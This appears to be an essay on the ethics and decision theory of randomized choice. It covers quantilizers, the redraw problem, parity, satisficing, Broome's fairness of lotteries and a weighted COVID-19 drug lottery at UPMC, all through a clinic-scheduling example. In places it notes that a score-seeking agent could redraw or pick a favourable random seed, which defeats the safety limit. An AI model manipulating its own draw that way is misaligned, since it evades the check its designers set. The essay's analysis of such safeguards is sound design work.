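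The Bayesian argument fails here because the agent's memory is limited. With unlimited memory, an agent that randomizes as it goes along behaves like one that picks a complete deterministic plan at random and sticks to it, so the best of those plans must do at least as well as the random pick. But a driver who cannot keep track of the stop signs cannot follow a plan that lists which ones to ignore.

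Pigeons seem to randomize when a pattern is too long for them to learn. In a 1993 experiment by Machado, which Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and were more likely to get food the more evenly their pecks covered all possible sequences of a given length. The ideal pattern is to alternate left and right for length one, and to repeat LLRR for length two. The birds learned both. For length three, the ideal is to repeat LLLRLRRR, which none of them found. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

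An AI agent with no record of its earlier choices has the same problem as the driver. If the clinic wants a tenth of its early slots to go to people who book by telephone, an agent without a record can get close by giving them each slot with a probability of one in ten. But a clinic can easily keep a record, which lets the agent meet the target exactly by giving them every tenth slot. Limited memory is therefore a poor reason for an agent with a database of appointments to randomize, though it is a good one for a program that receives far more data than it can store.

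### Opponents who can predict the agent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who makes a fixed choice will lose to an opponent who always knows the player's strategy in advance. If the player's strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, knowing it doesn't help the opponent. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian argument, which assumes that how an agent chooses doesn't affect the world it faces. In this game, the player's way of choosing affects what the opponent does.

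Zollman discusses a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which someone must travel to Aleppo or Damascus and Death waits in whichever city an oracle predicts. If the oracle can foresee a decision to flip a coin but not the result, flipping the coin raises the traveller's chance of survival from zero to one half. Similarly, the professional poker player Annie Duke found that her opponent Erik Seidel adapted to changes in her play faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that limited how much she could lose whatever he did, and beat him.

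Zollman argues that in these cases the player benefits from the opponent's uncertainty, and that the player's own uncertainty is only a means to it. A poker player can use the exact value of a hidden card to decide, by a fixed rule, whether to bluff, and an opponent who cannot see the card is just as uncertain as if the player had flipped a coin. Flipping a coin doesn't help if the opponent can tell the result from the player's face.

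Some of the clinic's patients may find out what raises their scores. If reporting severe pain reliably wins the early slot, some will exaggerate. Under the 0.3-quantilizer, a patient in third place has no reason to exaggerate to reach first, because all three schedules in the top fraction have the same chance of being chosen. A patient in fourth place still has a reason to, because moving up to third brings a one-third chance of getting the slot.

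### The redraw problem

Zollman raises a difficulty for anyone who strictly prefers a random draw to one of its possible results. Suppose a traveller prefers flipping a coin between two flights to booking the shorter one, and the coin lands on the side assigned to the shorter one. By the traveller's own standard, they are now worse off than before the flip, and flipping again would be an improvement. The traveller would even have preferred not to know how the coin landed.

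Suppose the clinic's draw picks Chen. Chen's schedule scores 8 points and a new draw would average 9, so an agent that trusts its scores has a reason to redraw. It has a better reason to stop drawing and choose Ana's schedule. If the clinic allowed one redraw and the agent used it only when the first draw picked Chen, Ana and Ben would each get the slot 44 per cent of the time and Chen 11 per cent. With unlimited redraws, the agent would keep drawing until it got Ana, which is the same result as choosing the highest score, only slower.

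Redrawing also undermines the limit on hidden harms. The 0.3-quantilizer can make a schedule at most 3.3 times as likely as it was when the receptionist booked appointments. One redraw makes Ana's and Ben's schedules 4.4 times as likely, and unlimited redraws make Ana's ten times as likely. If Ana's schedule is the one without the blood test, the patient who needs the test again faces the worst case that the designer wanted to avoid.

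A designer who distrusts the scores has reason to forbid redrawing. The agent objects to Chen's schedule only because it scored lower, and the designer introduced the draw so that the clinic would rely less on the scores. Being picked at random does not make Chen's schedule more likely to be the faulty one.

Designers can face the redraw problem too. In the blood test example with unknown probabilities, Chen's schedule is worth 2 in the worst case, Ana's 4 and a new draw 7. A designer who applied the worst-case standard again after seeing either result would also want to redraw. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the standard to the whole policy, including what happens after an unwelcome result. Always accepting the first result has a worst-case value of 7. Redrawing once if the result is Chen has a worst-case value of about 6.7, because it makes Ana's and Ben's schedules more likely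 and either could be faulty. Redrawing until Ana comes up has a worst-case value of 4.

The designer's choice of policy therefore justifies the draw, which the agent's ranking of the schedules cannot do. Zollman concludes that any theory on which people prefer random choices has to explain why they should stick to the result. For a person, sticking to it means following through on a choice that no longer looks best. A designer can avoid relying on anyone's resolve by having a separate program make one draw and pass the result to the agent. The agent should have no control over the seed, since an agent that aims for a high score has a reason to choose one that favours Ana.

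The number of bookings a policy covers also matters. Over 300 days with the same odds, each of the three positions in the ranking will win about 100 times, and a designer who was content with the odds will probably be content with the totals. A single decision with very high stakes doesn't average out this way, so the designer must be prepared for a result that looks bad and that no later draw will make up for.

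### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished between choosing and picking. As Sunstein explains in *Cass Sunstein*, an interview about the paper's influence, we choose when our preferences between the options determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent between them. A shopper facing two identical cans of soup has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than the other, so she picks.

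Picking doesn't require a coin. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The shopper who grabs the nearest can has picked without a lottery, and so has a program that takes the first of several tied schedules in its list. If Ana's, Ben's and Chen's schedules were equally good, the clinic could use a coin, but the tie would give it no reason to prefer a coin to another way of picking.

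It is also hard to defend the claim that the three schedules are equally good. If the staff say that a one-point gap makes no difference to how good a schedule is, then Ana's schedule is as good as Ben's and Ben's is as good as Chen's, so Ana's is as good as Chen's. If they apply the same reasoning down the whole list, the schedule that scores 10 is as good as the one that scores 1, which nobody at the clinic believes. The staff could reasonably say instead that they can't trust the scores to within a point, but then the draw is a precaution against scoring errors rather than a way to break a tie.

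On the standard theory of rational choice, every decision either is a tie or has a best option that the agent needs to find. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, observes that no choice is difficult in principle for someone maximizing a value, though the calculation may be difficult. Many people would find this a strange description of choosing between two careers.

### Options that are on a par

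The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the standard theory leaves out a way options can compare. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) starts with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You taste both and find neither better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, would make it better than the sorbet. But you may well find neither better even with the cream. In that case, the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

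The same test works for the clinic's patients. Suppose Ana needs the early slot to end weeks of pain, and Ben needs it to keep his job. The staff conclude that neither case is stronger. Then they learn that the early slot would also save Ben a long bus journey. This makes his case slightly stronger, so if the two cases were equal before, he should now come first. If the staff still think that neither case is stronger, the cases were not equal to begin with.

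Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has some size but favours neither side. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. The clinic's staff could therefore say that Ana's schedule is on a par with Ben's, and Ben's with Chen's, without having to say that Ana's is on a par with Chen's.

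Each way of comparing options has its own appropriate response, according to Chang:

| How the options compare | What a person should do |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Pick either, for example with a coin |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | Take one arbitrarily, since reason has nothing to offer |

Committing means putting your will behind a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. Chang believes this creates a new reason for that option, which can make it the one you have most reason to choose. Drifting means taking an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please your parents. Chang allows both but calls it "intrinsically irrational" to settle such a choice with a coin, because flipping a coin means treating options that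 differ significantly as if they were equal.

Chang applies this to machines in *Human in the Loop!*. A machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain, when its options cannot be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. But when the options are on a par, a coin flip is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. Chang distinguishes this kind of permissibility from outside reasons for choosing in a certain way, such as saving time.

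This distinction allows many of the random choices that designers want agents to make. A quantilizer draws at random because it is uncertain about the scores, and Chang accepts such uncertainty as a reason to flip a coin. A clinic that draws at random to be fair to its patients also has a reason beyond how the schedules compare. Chang's objection applies most clearly to an agent that flips a coin between Ana and Ben because it cannot rank them and therefore treats them as tied.

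Chang thinks current AI systems are built to make this mistake. She wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that AI works on the assumption that either one option is better or the two are equally good, in which case "you can just flip a coin". *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a 2025 talk that used hiring as an example. Designers have to trade off productivity, reliability and moral goodness, and they often assign weights to these and adjust them until the results look acceptable. Chang thinks this overlooks the possibility that two candidates are on a par.

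Chang's remedy is for AI systems to recognize hard choices and hand them to people. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that a machine cannot make commitments on our behalf. The interviewer suggests that such a machine would make bad decisions only in hard cases, which are the minority. Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Even if none of their decisions is bad, the child ends up living the parents' idea of a life. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her current project, funded by a UK research grant, to design AI systems that recognize hard choices and hand them to people.

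*Randomization vs. Selection*, a paper in *Management Science*, gives another reason to be careful with coins when options are not equal. It shows that systematically randomizing between options that a person cannot compare can lead to a chain of losses, but finds no such losses when the person is indifferent. Suppose the clinic's agent flips a coin whenever someone proposes a schedule that is on a par with the current one. It might move the slot from Ana at 8.00 to Ben, and then from Ben to Ana at 8.20, although everyone agrees that 8.00 is better for Ana than 8.20. The paper's solution is to select an option deliberately. Drawing once and keeping the result would also help in this example.

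Chang's own case against choosing by coin flip is less convincing. If it is rational to drift into a legal career because it is the easiest path, it is hard to see why it would be irrational to enter it because a coin came up heads, since neither the ease of the path nor the coin settles which career is better. Chang could reply that drifters still choose for themselves, while people who flip coins leave the choice to something else. But that objection is about who decides, and it would also apply to drifting into whatever career one's parents prefer.

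Chang's objection also depends on parity being the right explanation of hard choices. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better than" is vague in such cases. If so, her own list permits a coin. The worst-case standard can also favour a coin precisely when values conflict. Zollman's example is a traveller choosing between a flight that protects a career and one that allows more time with family. If any weighting of the two values is reasonable, each flight is worth 0 under its least favourable weighting, while a fair coin is worth 0.5 under all of them. This brings back the redraw problem, since the compromise disappears as soon as the coin lands. Over hundreds of bookings, though, a clinic that chose at random between easing pain and saving jobs would do a good deal of both.

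It is less clear how commitment could settle a choice between patients. Someone who commits to philosophy over law lives with that commitment themselves, but a receptionist's commitment to Ana gives Ben no obvious reason to accept losing the slot. The staff could instead commit to a general priority, such as relieving pain before protecting jobs, and apply it to everyone. This would use Chang's method to produce a ranking, and the agent would not need a coin or a human decision for each booking. The agent must first notice that such cases exist, which it cannot do if it combines pain and jobs into a single score from the start.

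### Settling for less than the best

An agent that picks at random from a set of acceptable actions sometimes takes one that scores lower than another it could have taken. Satisficing consequentialism also permits this, since it holds that an act is right if its results are good enough. Supporters of the theory hoped this would make morality less demanding. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of the theory allows people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

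Suppose Ana's schedule is already in the clinic's system and will take effect unless someone changes it, and the agent replaces it with Chen's. Chen's schedule still meets the standard of 8, but if the scores are right, the agent has actively made things 2 points worse and nobody has gained overall. Most people would think the agent had done something wrong.

Some satisficers respond that people may choose less than the best option when the best would require too great a sacrifice. Bradley argues that this does not save the theory. It would not justify a draw at the clinic in any case, because the agent has already calculated all ten scores, and booking Ana takes no more effort than booking Chen. Richard Yetter Chappell defends a version of satisficing that limits how much effort morality can require but expects people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. Slater rejects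 this version too in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. Even if Chappell is right, the agent would have to book Ana, since she is the best choice at the same effort. A defender of the draw therefore needs to show that the clinic gains something from it.

One reply is that the clinic should judge its rule for choosing, and that a good rule can have some bad results. Zollman finds a use for random rules in J. J. C. Smart's defence of utilitarianism. In an updated version of Smart's example, a bar is pleasant unless it is too crowded. If everyone follows the same fixed rule, the bar is either packed or empty. A rule that tells everyone to go with a certain probability avoids both, and is easier to explain and fairer than a list of who may go. Whoever sets the rule has a reason to prefer that people choose at random, even though no individual has a reason to prefer choosing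 at random to simply going or staying at home.

Copies of the same AI agent can easily face this situation. Suppose 100 clinics use one program, and each has to send a patient to one of two scanning centres that can take 60 patients each. If every copy chooses the centre with the higher rating, 40 patients arrive to find it full. If every copy chooses at random with equal odds, one of the centres gets more than 60 patients only about 3.5 per cent of the time. About half of the copies then choose the lower-rated centre, but this works much better than sending everyone to the higher-rated one. If the copies could communicate, they could divide the patients evenly without choosing at random.

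In *Utilitarianism for and against*, a 1973 book with Bernard Williams, Smart also criticized "rule worship", which means following a rule even when breaking it would prevent suffering. The clinic's staff are open to this criticism if they know that Chen's schedule is worse today but use it anyway because the draw selected it.

The reply from rules works only if nobody can reliably recognize the exceptions in time. A low score from the agent doesn't identify an exception, because the designer distrusts the score, but a doctor's check might. If a doctor finds that Chen's schedule omits a blood test, the clinic should discard that schedule and draw again. The designer has reason to forbid redrawing because of a score, but here the objection comes from outside the score. If the doctor instead confirms the scores of all three schedules, the clinic no longer has a safety reason to draw and should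 give the slot to Ana, unless it has another reason, such as fairness, to give Ben and Chen a chance.

The rule also has to be better than the other rules the clinic could follow. In Carey's comparison, always taking the top score had a better guarantee than the 0.3-quantilizer when the receptionist's choices did very little hidden harm. Bradley's objection is correct in that case, because the protection is worth less than what the clinic loses by accepting worse schedules.

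## When is a lottery a fair way to decide between people?

If a doctor has confirmed the clinic's scores, and Ana and Ben need the early appointment equally, the clinic no longer has a safety reason to choose at random. Many people would still want it to flip a coin rather than simply give the slot to Ana.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this intuition to object to John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for utilitarianism. One of Harsanyi's three assumptions was that a society should rank its options by expected utility, as a rational individual does. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, this assumption rules out any preference for the coin, because a draw between two equally good results is worth as much as either of them. Diamond thought the coin was better than choosing either result directly, because it was fair.

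The need to break a tie doesn't explain why the coin is better. John Broome remarks, in a passage quoted in *The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen, 2022), that people also flip coins to choose a restaurant, but not to be fair to the restaurants. Veldhuijzen's own example is deciding who starts a game. If moving first is an advantage, as in chess, fairness gives the players a reason to draw lots. Otherwise they just need some way to begin.

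### Claims and shares

In papers from 1984 and 1990, Broome set out the best-known theory of why lotteries can be fair. It starts from people's claims, which are reasons, owed to them personally, for giving them a good. The clinic owes it to Ben to treat his illness, so his illness gives him a claim to the slot. It might be convenient to see Ben first because he lives next door, but the clinic doesn't owe him that, so the convenience adds nothing to his claim. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, among other things, but a need is not always enough. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner might have a claim to one from a neighbour they have helped before, but not from many other people.

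According to Broome, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes this as a formula. If a good comes in N equal parts, then

a person's fair share = N × strength of that person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims

Two people with equal claims to some grain should get half each. Half a donor heart is useless, so if they have equal claims to a heart, a lottery should give each of them an equal chance of getting it. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's, she should have a two-thirds chance and he should have a one-third chance.

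This kind of fairness depends only on how people fare compared with each other. If Ana and Ben have equal claims and neither gets the slot, the clinic has been perfectly fair to them but has wasted an appointment. Broome therefore separates the requirement that claims be satisfied from the requirement that they be satisfied proportionally. Only the second is about fairness, and the clinic has to weigh it against the first.

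| What the clinic does | Equal chances? | Equal results? | Does a patient benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the slot empty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flips a coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the slot to Ana | No | No | Yes |

A coin flip is a compromise that is less fair than leaving the slot empty but fairer than choosing Ana, and it doesn't waste the appointment. People sometimes reject this compromise. Piller describes siblings who disagree about a family outing and would each rather stay at home than see the other win a draw. In medicine, though, the benefit of treating someone is nearly always large enough to justify the unequal result.

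A large benefit can also be a reason not to hold a lottery. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that if a rescuer can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure. But he thinks the rescuer should save the five without a toss, because saving four more lives matters more than fairness.

Several critics think Broome's notion of fairness is too narrow. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to the idea that fairness only requires treating claims alike and never requires satisfying them. Piller considers a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. Every student has the same chance of a good mark, so on Broome's theory the teacher treats them all fairly. Piller accepts this but says the teacher wrongs the students in another way, by not giving their work the attention it deserves. Whether or not we call such treatment unfair, equal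 chances don't excuse an organization for withholding something it could have given to everyone. For example, a clinic with enough appointments for all its patients can't justify turning some away by choosing them at random.

Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, points out another limit. If fairness is only about claims, it can't guide us in distributing goods that nobody is owed. Someone giving away a spare concert ticket would then have no reason of fairness to draw lots among friends, though many people would think that was the fair thing to do.

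### What does the loser get?

Broome wrote that an equal chance gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers took this to mean that a chance is a small benefit, which partly makes up for not getting the good. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defended a similar idea, that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal chances.

Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that chances are not benefits of this kind. Suppose you and another person are in the sea, and the only rescuer can save just one of you. The rescuer will either flip a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, you have no selfish reason to prefer the coin. Your prospect of survival is 50 per cent either way, and treating the coin's "chance" as a further benefit would count the same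 thing twice. Henning also imagines that you lose the flip, and then hear that the authorities may cancel it and hold a new draw with worse odds for you. You would gladly give up the old chance for the new one, however small the new one was.

Piller replies that this misunderstands Broome. The clinic can treat Ana and Ben equally or unequally both in the chances it gives them and in what they end up with. Tossing a coin makes their chances equal, and it can do that without leaving Ben anything of value. This seems to me the better reading of Broome, but it relies more on the idea that giving people equal chances is a way of treating them equally, and Henning could ask why it is a better way than consulting the name on the paper.

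The fairness argument helps with the redraw problem, the temptation to draw again after an unwelcome result. Henning observes that a person has a real 50 per cent chance only if whoever runs the draw treats the result as binding. If the clinic would have flipped again after any win for Ben, he never had an even chance. A clinic that flips a coin to be fair therefore has to accept the first result.

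### Keeping bad reasons out

The political scientist Peter Stone argues instead that lotteries are for keeping bad reasons out of a decision, which they do by keeping out all reasons. He calls this the sanitizing effect. The clinic's receptionist might unknowingly favour patients who are polite or who share her accent, and tossing a coin would prevent this. Stone argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that the usual arguments for lotteries, which appeal to indeterminacy, fairness and incentives, all depend on this effect. For example, patients have less reason to flatter or bribe the receptionist if she doesn't choose who gets the slot.

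A lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's test in *The Luck of the Draw* is whether the bad reasons a lottery excludes outweigh the good ones. If Ana is in much more pain than Ben, a clinic that tossed a coin would ignore the most important fact about them. But if the clinic has already considered all the relevant facts and found the two equal, a lottery wouldn't exclude any good reasons.

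Stone and Broome can disagree about whether a draw was fair. Henning describes a coin that everybody reasonably believes to be fair. After the flip, scientists discover that it was heavily biased, so the loser hardly had a chance. Stone (2009) says in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* that fairness of treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good. No bad reason affected this decision, so on Stone's account it is hard to see what went wrong. On Broome's theory, the loser has a complaint because the chances were unequal. Most people would probably want another flip with a better coin, which suggests that real chances matter to them as well as honest intentions.

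Henning's main objection to accounts like Stone's is that other methods keep out bad reasons just as well. The rescuer could save whichever person has the next birthday or blinks next, or could simply pick one. These methods need not give both people an equal chance, and none implies that one life is worth more. Someone might answer that a rescuer who simply picks could be acting on a hidden prejudice. Henning replies that such a prejudice would also keep the rescuer from holding a lottery, because a sexist is unlikely to recognize in the first place that a woman and a man have equal claims.

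Tossing a coin removes bias from the choice between people judged to have equal claims. That is an improvement even though the coin can't correct a biased judgement about whose claims are equal, and a clinic can have its judgements of need checked separately. Other people can also check a draw by inspecting the coin or rerunning the program, whereas nobody can verify that a receptionist picked arbitrarily. Henning accepts that lotteries can be useful and denies only that morality requires them. His argument is strongest for a lone rescuer with seconds to act, and weaker for an organization that makes the same kind of decision every day and has to justify the pattern of its choices.

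### When claims differ in strength

Many defenders of lotteries recommend them only when people's claims are equal. Broome also allows weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. He thinks a weaker claim still requires some satisfaction, so a stronger one should not simply override it.

Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, I need it to save my little finger, and your life is about a thousand times as important as my finger. A proportional lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. The philosopher Brad Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with your life, and thinks it completely fair for you to get it.

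Piller has two replies. The first is that the example mixes fairness with benefit. Saving a life does far more good than saving a finger, and on Broome's view that alone could settle the matter. Piller suggests a case in which both people would benefit equally. Two colleagues finish a job early, and one of them can go home. If their contributions were almost the same, say 51 and 49 per cent, it would be harsh to give the one who did slightly less no chance. If they were 90 and 10 per cent, a weighted lottery would give the one who did less a one in ten chance of going home, which seems quite unfair to the other.

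The other reply is that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery in the 90–10 case. A weighted lottery is fair in the chances it gives, but it may lead to an unfair result. As the claims become more unequal, it becomes less unfair to deny the weaker one a chance and more unfair if the weaker one wins. At some point it is fairer to satisfy the stronger claim. Broome recommends lotteries when the claims are "equal or roughly equal" and fairness is important. His theory doesn't specify how close the claims must be, so anyone who runs a weighted lottery has to choose a cut-off and defend it.

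Anyone who runs a weighted lottery also has to choose the weights. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, argue that this is almost impossible. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, the second should have a small chance of getting it. If the second will lose an arm instead, the chance should be larger, but nobody can calculate how much larger. Since fairness can't require the impossible, they conclude that it doesn't require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. They add that Broome excludes the authorities and rules that might have supplied the numbers.

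Sharadin answers that the formula requires only the relative strengths of people's claims. We may have no idea how strong a dying patient's claim is in absolute terms, but if two patients will both die without the medicine, we know that their chances should be equal. He also points out that the difficulty isn't specific to lotteries. On any plausible theory, we need to know how strong people's claims are to divide money or grain between those with unequal claims. If we can't measure the strengths exactly, we should use rough rules that come close.

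I find the answer convincing as a defence of Broome's principle, but knowing the relative strengths of claims is still a demanding requirement. If the clinic's scores of 10, 9 and 8 measure those strengths, proportional chances are 37 per cent for Ana, 33 for Ben and 30 for Chen. If the clinic measured from 7 instead of zero, the scores would be 3, 2 and 1, and the chances would be 50, 33 and 17 per cent, even though the ranking and the gaps are the same. Piller notes that standard utility theory gives only a scale of this kind, like degrees Celsius, on which it makes no sense to call one thing twice as hot as another. When one patient stands to lose an arm and another a finger, Piller would accept any chance from about 75 to 98 per cent for the first, and suggests drawing the weight at random from such a range. If every weight in the range is equally likely, that patient's overall chance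 is exactly 86.5 per cent, so this method also produces a precise number.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that a chance gives some satisfaction but calls it "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcome. It counts only when the options are equally fair in outcome, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. On this view, if Ana's claim is even slightly stronger than Ben's, she should get the slot.

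Broome replies to views like this that a tiny difference in need shouldn't take someone from an even chance to none. He also argues that the fairness of a lottery would hardly be worth anything if any difference in claims, however small, could outweigh it. Piller likes this argument but admits that it won't persuade someone who denies that lotteries are fair between unequal claims. Lazenby's ranking also has a practical problem. A computer that scores patients to three decimal places will almost never find an exact tie, so it would almost never hold a lottery, and patients would lose by a thousandth of a point, a difference no doctor would take seriously.

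Weighted lotteries can also be used when the groups differ in size. When a rescuer can save either five people or one, philosophers have proposed saving the five, giving both groups an equal chance, or weighting the chances by numbers. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues that objections by T. M. Scanlon and Iwao Hirose don't refute the weighted option, and gives a new argument for it from fairness and Pareto-optimality. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. One way to combine the two ideas is to draw one of the six names at random, which gives each person a one-in-six chance of being drawn. If the name belongs to one of the five, the rescuer can save the other four as well without making anyone worse off, and it would be wasteful not to. The five then have a five-sixths chance of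 rescue and the one has a one-sixth chance. This respects everyone's claim to a chance, but one time in six, four more people die than if the rescuer had saved the five, so Broome's point that the greater good can override fairness still applies.

### Lotteries that run over time

In *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, Le Blevennec (2023) discusses Gerard Vong's objection about timing. Two sailors, A and B, fall into a stormy sea, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain holds a lottery, and B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in. On Broome's original account, as Vong reads it, A has had a chance and drops out, and the captain holds a new lottery between B, C and D. A and B then each have an overall chance of 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six, while C and D each have one in three, so the sailors who fell in later have twice the chance for no good reason.

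Vong would ignore the first result and give all four sailors a one-in-four chance. Broome objects that this is unfair to B, who has already won. If sailors kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Vong replies with a case in which B wins a defective buoy, but the captain then finds a good one, throws it to B, and throws the defective one to A. B has no complaint, so Vong concludes that winning an earlier lottery creates no special claim. Le Blevennec reverses the example. If B wins the good buoy but the captain gives it to A and leaves B with the defective one, B does seem to have a complaint.

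She proposes a weighted second draw, based on a suggestion by Broome. B gets the chance A would have had as well as his own, for a total of 50 per cent, and C and D get 25 per cent each. Everyone's overall chance is then one in four, and B's win still counts. If a fifth sailor, E, falls in after B wins again, B should get four chances in five and E one. In general, if m people have already taken part, the current winner should have m chances for each newcomer's one. Programmers use the same rule, called reservoir sampling, to pick a random item from a list whose length they don't know in advance.

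A clinic can usually avoid the problem by closing the list before it draws. People who call after the deadline go into the next draw. Repeated draws raise the question of whether someone who lost last week should have the same chance this week as someone new. Lazenby thinks that if one person has already had a chance, that is a reason, other things equal, to give the next one to someone else. He argues that theories on which a lottery merely expresses equal respect can't explain this. But a patient who has lost five draws is still ill and may be getting worse. If the patient is getting worse, their claim has become stronger, which could outweigh the chances they have already had.

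### A weighted lottery in Pittsburgh

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a health system with 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 courses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab. This antibody drug helped prevent COVID-19 in people with weakened immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC distributed the drug.

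More than 200,000 patients were potentially eligible. A committee rejected both first come, first served and referral by doctors, because it expected these methods to favour people who already had good access to care. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severely weakened immune systems. This is close to what Broome's theory recommends, because UPMC put much stronger claims first and used chance only within a group whose needs were more alike.

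UPMC searched its medical records and entered all 10,834 patients automatically. It entered 1,800 of them twice because they lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which it defined as those scoring at least 80 out of 100 on an index of poverty, housing, education and employment. Staff who didn't know the patients' identities ran the draw with an online random number generator, and two of them watched to make sure the draw followed the rules. With 12,634 entries for 450 courses, one entry gave a patient about a 3.6 per cent chance and two entries gave about 7 per cent. In an unweighted lottery everyone would have had a 4.2 per cent chance, so the weighting lowered the chance of each patient with one entry by about 0.6 of a percentage point.

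The percentages in this table are shares of the eligible patients in each group.

| | Disadvantaged areas | Other areas | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,800 | 9,034 | 767 | 9,822 |
| Selected in the draw | 131 (7.3%) | 319 (3.5%) | 41 (5.3%) | 402 (4.1%) |
| Received the drug | 36 (2.0%) | 89 (1.0%) | 3 (0.4%) | 118 (1.2%) |

Patients from disadvantaged areas won 131 of the 450 courses, compared with about 75 expected without weighting. State guidelines did not permit UPMC to consider race directly. But 45 per cent of eligible Black patients lived in disadvantaged areas, compared with 14 per cent of white patients, so the weighting also helped Black patients, who won 41 courses instead of the expected 32.

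UPMC had two reasons for the second entry, and the first plausibly reflects a stronger claim in Broome's sense. People in disadvantaged areas were more likely to catch COVID-19, for example because of crowded housing or jobs they couldn't do from home, and a patient at greater risk needs protection more. The second was to slow the spread of the disease and reduce differences in death rates between groups. These are good aims, but they are mostly about benefits to other people and to society, not something owed to the particular patient. Broome would weigh them against fairness instead of counting them as part of it.

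The weights were also rough, since a patient whose neighbourhood scored 80 had twice the chance of one whose neighbourhood scored 79. McCreary and colleagues give reasons for a higher chance but not for exactly doubling it. Sharadin's answer applies here: a rough rule is acceptable if the organizers can't do better, and two entries are easy to explain and check.

Only 125 of the 450 selected patients received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 did not respond to repeated calls, and 46 turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had recently had COVID-19. The remaining 12 at first accepted but then changed their minds or could not be reached to arrange an appointment. A patient's real chance of getting the drug was therefore

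chance of selection × chance of receiving the drug once selected

The second factor was about 28 per cent for both disadvantaged and other areas, so patients from disadvantaged areas kept their two-to-one advantage. For Black patients it was only 7 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for white patients. Staff found Black patients harder to reach by telephone, more of them were ineligible by the time of the call, and slightly more declined. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Although Black patients had better odds than white patients in the draw, they were only about a third as likely to get the drug.

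Some of this is fair, because someone who understands the offer and turns it down had a real chance. But a patient doesn't have a real chance if the clinic has the wrong phone number or if they can't afford the treatment. The drug was free, but some patients had to pay for the injection, and those who refused often mentioned cost. UPMC had tried to prevent such problems by opening 22 treatment sites, arranging transport and home injections for some patients, and training staff to explain the drug in plain language. This wasn't enough to give everyone the chance that the lottery promised. Patients who lost the first draw did get more chances, because UPMC held a new one about every two weeks. By the time it ended the lottery in February 2022, everyone in the original group had received an offer.

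### Conditions for a fair lottery

Whether a person, a hospital or a computer program runs it, a lottery between people is fair only if it meets these conditions:

1. **Scarcity.** There isn't enough of the good for everyone with a claim, and dividing it would destroy most of its value.
2. **Inclusion.** Everyone with a relevant claim is in the draw, and nobody has extra chances because of duplicate records or the time they joined.
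3. **Similar claims.** Much stronger claims come first, and chance decides only between claims that are equal or close. On Lazenby's view they must be exactly equal.
4. **Justified odds.** Any difference in chances reflects a difference in claims that the organizer can explain to the person with the worse odds.
5. **A sound draw.** The chances are what the organizer says they are, and nobody can predict or influence the result.
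6. **A binding result.** The organizer repeats the draw only for a reason that would have applied whoever had won.
7. **Real access.** The winners can actually get the good, which means that the organizer can reach them and they can afford to accept.
8. **No overriding benefit.** Choosing directly would not do so much more good that it outweighs fairness, as it does when the choice is between five lives and one.

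## Is an AI agent's random choice a fair lottery?

In Pittsburgh, a committee set the odds with patients in mind and could explain why some patients had two entries. The odds in an AI agent's random choice usually aren't set this way. A quantilizer bases them on how often people have chosen each action, and a softmax policy calculates them from a score and a temperature. Neither method uses information about what anyone is owed, so the draw is a fair lottery only if the odds happen to match people's claims.

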